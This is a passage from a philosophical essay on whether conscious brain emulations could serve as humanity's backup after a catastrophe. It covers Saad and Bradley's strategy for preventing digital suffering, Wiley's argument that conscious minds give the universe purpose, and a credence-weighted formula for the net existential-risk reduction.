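Conscious emulations could still have a terrible future. For example, the bunker's commander might own its computers, make most of the inhabitants operate repair robots without rest, and reset anyone who complains to an earlier, more obedient state. Intelligent life from Earth would have survived, but Bostrom himself says a small population living on in misery would be an existential catastrophe. Frick, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, thinks the value of humanity gives us reason to keep it flourishing, but no reason to see that it "grimly soldiers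 on". The commander could also lock in this arrangement, so the misery might never end.

A small digital population can suffer a great deal. If the million ran at a thousand times human speed, they would live through a billion years of experience each calendar year. In eight years, they would have as much experience as all of humanity had in the last year before the war.

Saad, who proposed simulating whole societies, and the philosopher Adam Bradley argue that preventing digital suffering is an urgent problem. Digital minds could arrive with little warning and soon outnumber biological ones, and some might be capable of worse suffering than people or animals experience. Current methods for inspecting software reveal almost nothing about what, if anything, it feels. Behaviour is a poor guide, because even people can suffer without showing it.

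Saad and Bradley call their proposed strategy Access, Monitor, Prevent. For access, they use a second argument from Chalmers, about what Ana would feel with a brain of chips rather than whether she would feel anything. Suppose Ana sees red when she looks at an apple, but the version of her with chips would see green. Surgeons could get from one to the other in steps that each replace no more than a tenth of the brain, and at least one step would have to change her experience a lot. If they switched her back and forth across that step, the colour she saw would flip each time. But her brain would work exactly the same way before and after each switch, so she would insist that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that if the version with chips is conscious, its experience is much like Ana's.

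They would therefore allow engineers to create an advanced digital mind only if a series of small steps like this could connect it to a normally functioning human being. The engineers would then monitor the mind for signs that accompany suffering in people, such as complaints or particular patterns of brain activity, and keep it out of those states. They could do this by shielding it from distressing events or changing how it handled them.

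Emulation suits this strategy better than other routes to digital minds because an emulation copies the organisation of a human brain. Systems built by machine learning are organised so differently that they would almost certainly fail the test. Saad and Bradley accept that the rule is very restrictive. Under it, engineers could not remove an emulation's ability to feel pain, since no normal human brain works that way and the test would no longer apply. Saad and Bradley discuss ways to relax the rule, such as starting from people with unusual abilities or using each approved mind as the starting point for the next.

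The strategy would be hard to apply in the bunker. Its inhabitants have just lost almost everyone they knew, and a program that kept them from suffering would have to hide the war from them or dull their grief. Saad and Bradley want to prevent only suffering that is bad on the whole, and some grief may not be. Their strategy also doesn't rule out servitude, since the commander could pass every check by keeping his workers cheerful. Saad and Bradley say a full policy might need further rules, such as ones that protect digital minds' autonomy.

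The strategy also would not show that the emulations were conscious. It would prevent suffering equally well if they felt nothing, but the argument from backups depends on the survivors having lives worth living.

### Conscious minds as the highest purpose

Saad and Bradley treat consciousness in computers as a danger to control, while Wiley (2018), in *Mind Uploading and the Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, treats it as the thing most worth saving. Wiley, who is affiliated with Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation, wants to give uploading a better motive than the wish to live longer, which can sound narcissistic.

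He starts from the premise that only conscious minds can give the universe a purpose, because any purpose would need somebody to experience it. He leaves open what the purpose is and whether there is one. He then argues that intelligent species probably learn to run minds on computers before they learn to travel between stars. Such minds could settle the galaxy in a few million years. Since nobody has arrived here, he concludes that other technological species must be extremely rare and that humanity may be responsible for almost all the purpose in the galaxy.

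A species that stays on one planet will eventually meet a disaster it can't survive. Wiley thinks one solar system isn't safe enough either, because a gamma-ray burst could hit all of it, and wars and self-destructive ideologies would spread between its planets. Conscious minds therefore have to settle other stars, which he thinks only digital ones can realistically reach. He prefers uploads to other kinds of AI because they would also preserve individual people and the human way of thinking. By this reasoning, the war in the test case would be a disaster, but what matters most would survive.

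If alien minds are common, as they may be, the universe could keep its purpose without us. Wiley replies that humanity should still want a part in it, but that is a much weaker reason than being the only ones who can preserve that purpose. To the objection that digital minds might themselves destroy humanity, he replies that countries will compete to build them anyway, and that staying in one place is certain to be fatal in the end. He is probably right about staying in one place over millions of years, but on that timescale there is no need to hurry, and a century spent making the technology safe would be a short delay.

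His first premise also makes his case unusually sensitive to doubts about consciousness. If the million emulations felt nothing, then by his account all the purpose humanity had given the galaxy would have ended when the last biological human died. His argument also doesn't require the surviving minds to be happy. The commander's exhausted workers are conscious, so they would keep the universe's purpose going, but most people would not consider their future good.

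### Allowing for doubt

Someone who is unsure whether digital survivors would count can put a number on the doubt. Let q be their credence, or degree of belief, that the survivors would count as humanity in a good enough state. The earlier formula then becomes

net reduction = q × a × s × p − t

As before, p is the existential risk without digital people, a is the share of that risk still to come when they arrive, s is the share of the remaining risk that they remove, and t is the risk the transition adds. The variable q applies only when digital people help by surviving a catastrophe instead of preventing it.

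Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that the emulations would be conscious. If they are conscious, this person gives a 70 per cent chance that they count as humanity without any biological humans, and if they count, a 75 per cent chance that they live decent and free lives. Multiplying these gives a q of 42 per cent, which doesn't depend on whether Ana herself survived.

In the earlier example, digital people removed 0.25 percentage points of existential risk. With a q of 42 per cent, they remove about 0.105 points. If the transition adds 0.15 points, the net effect is a reduction of 0.1 points for someone with no doubts about the survivors, but an increase of 0.045 points for someone with a q of 42 per cent. Even this result favours digital people too much, because the formula treats a future of endless misery as no worse than extinction. Anyone who fully accepts Finneron-Burns's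 definition has a q of zero, so for them backups alone would not justify any transition risk.
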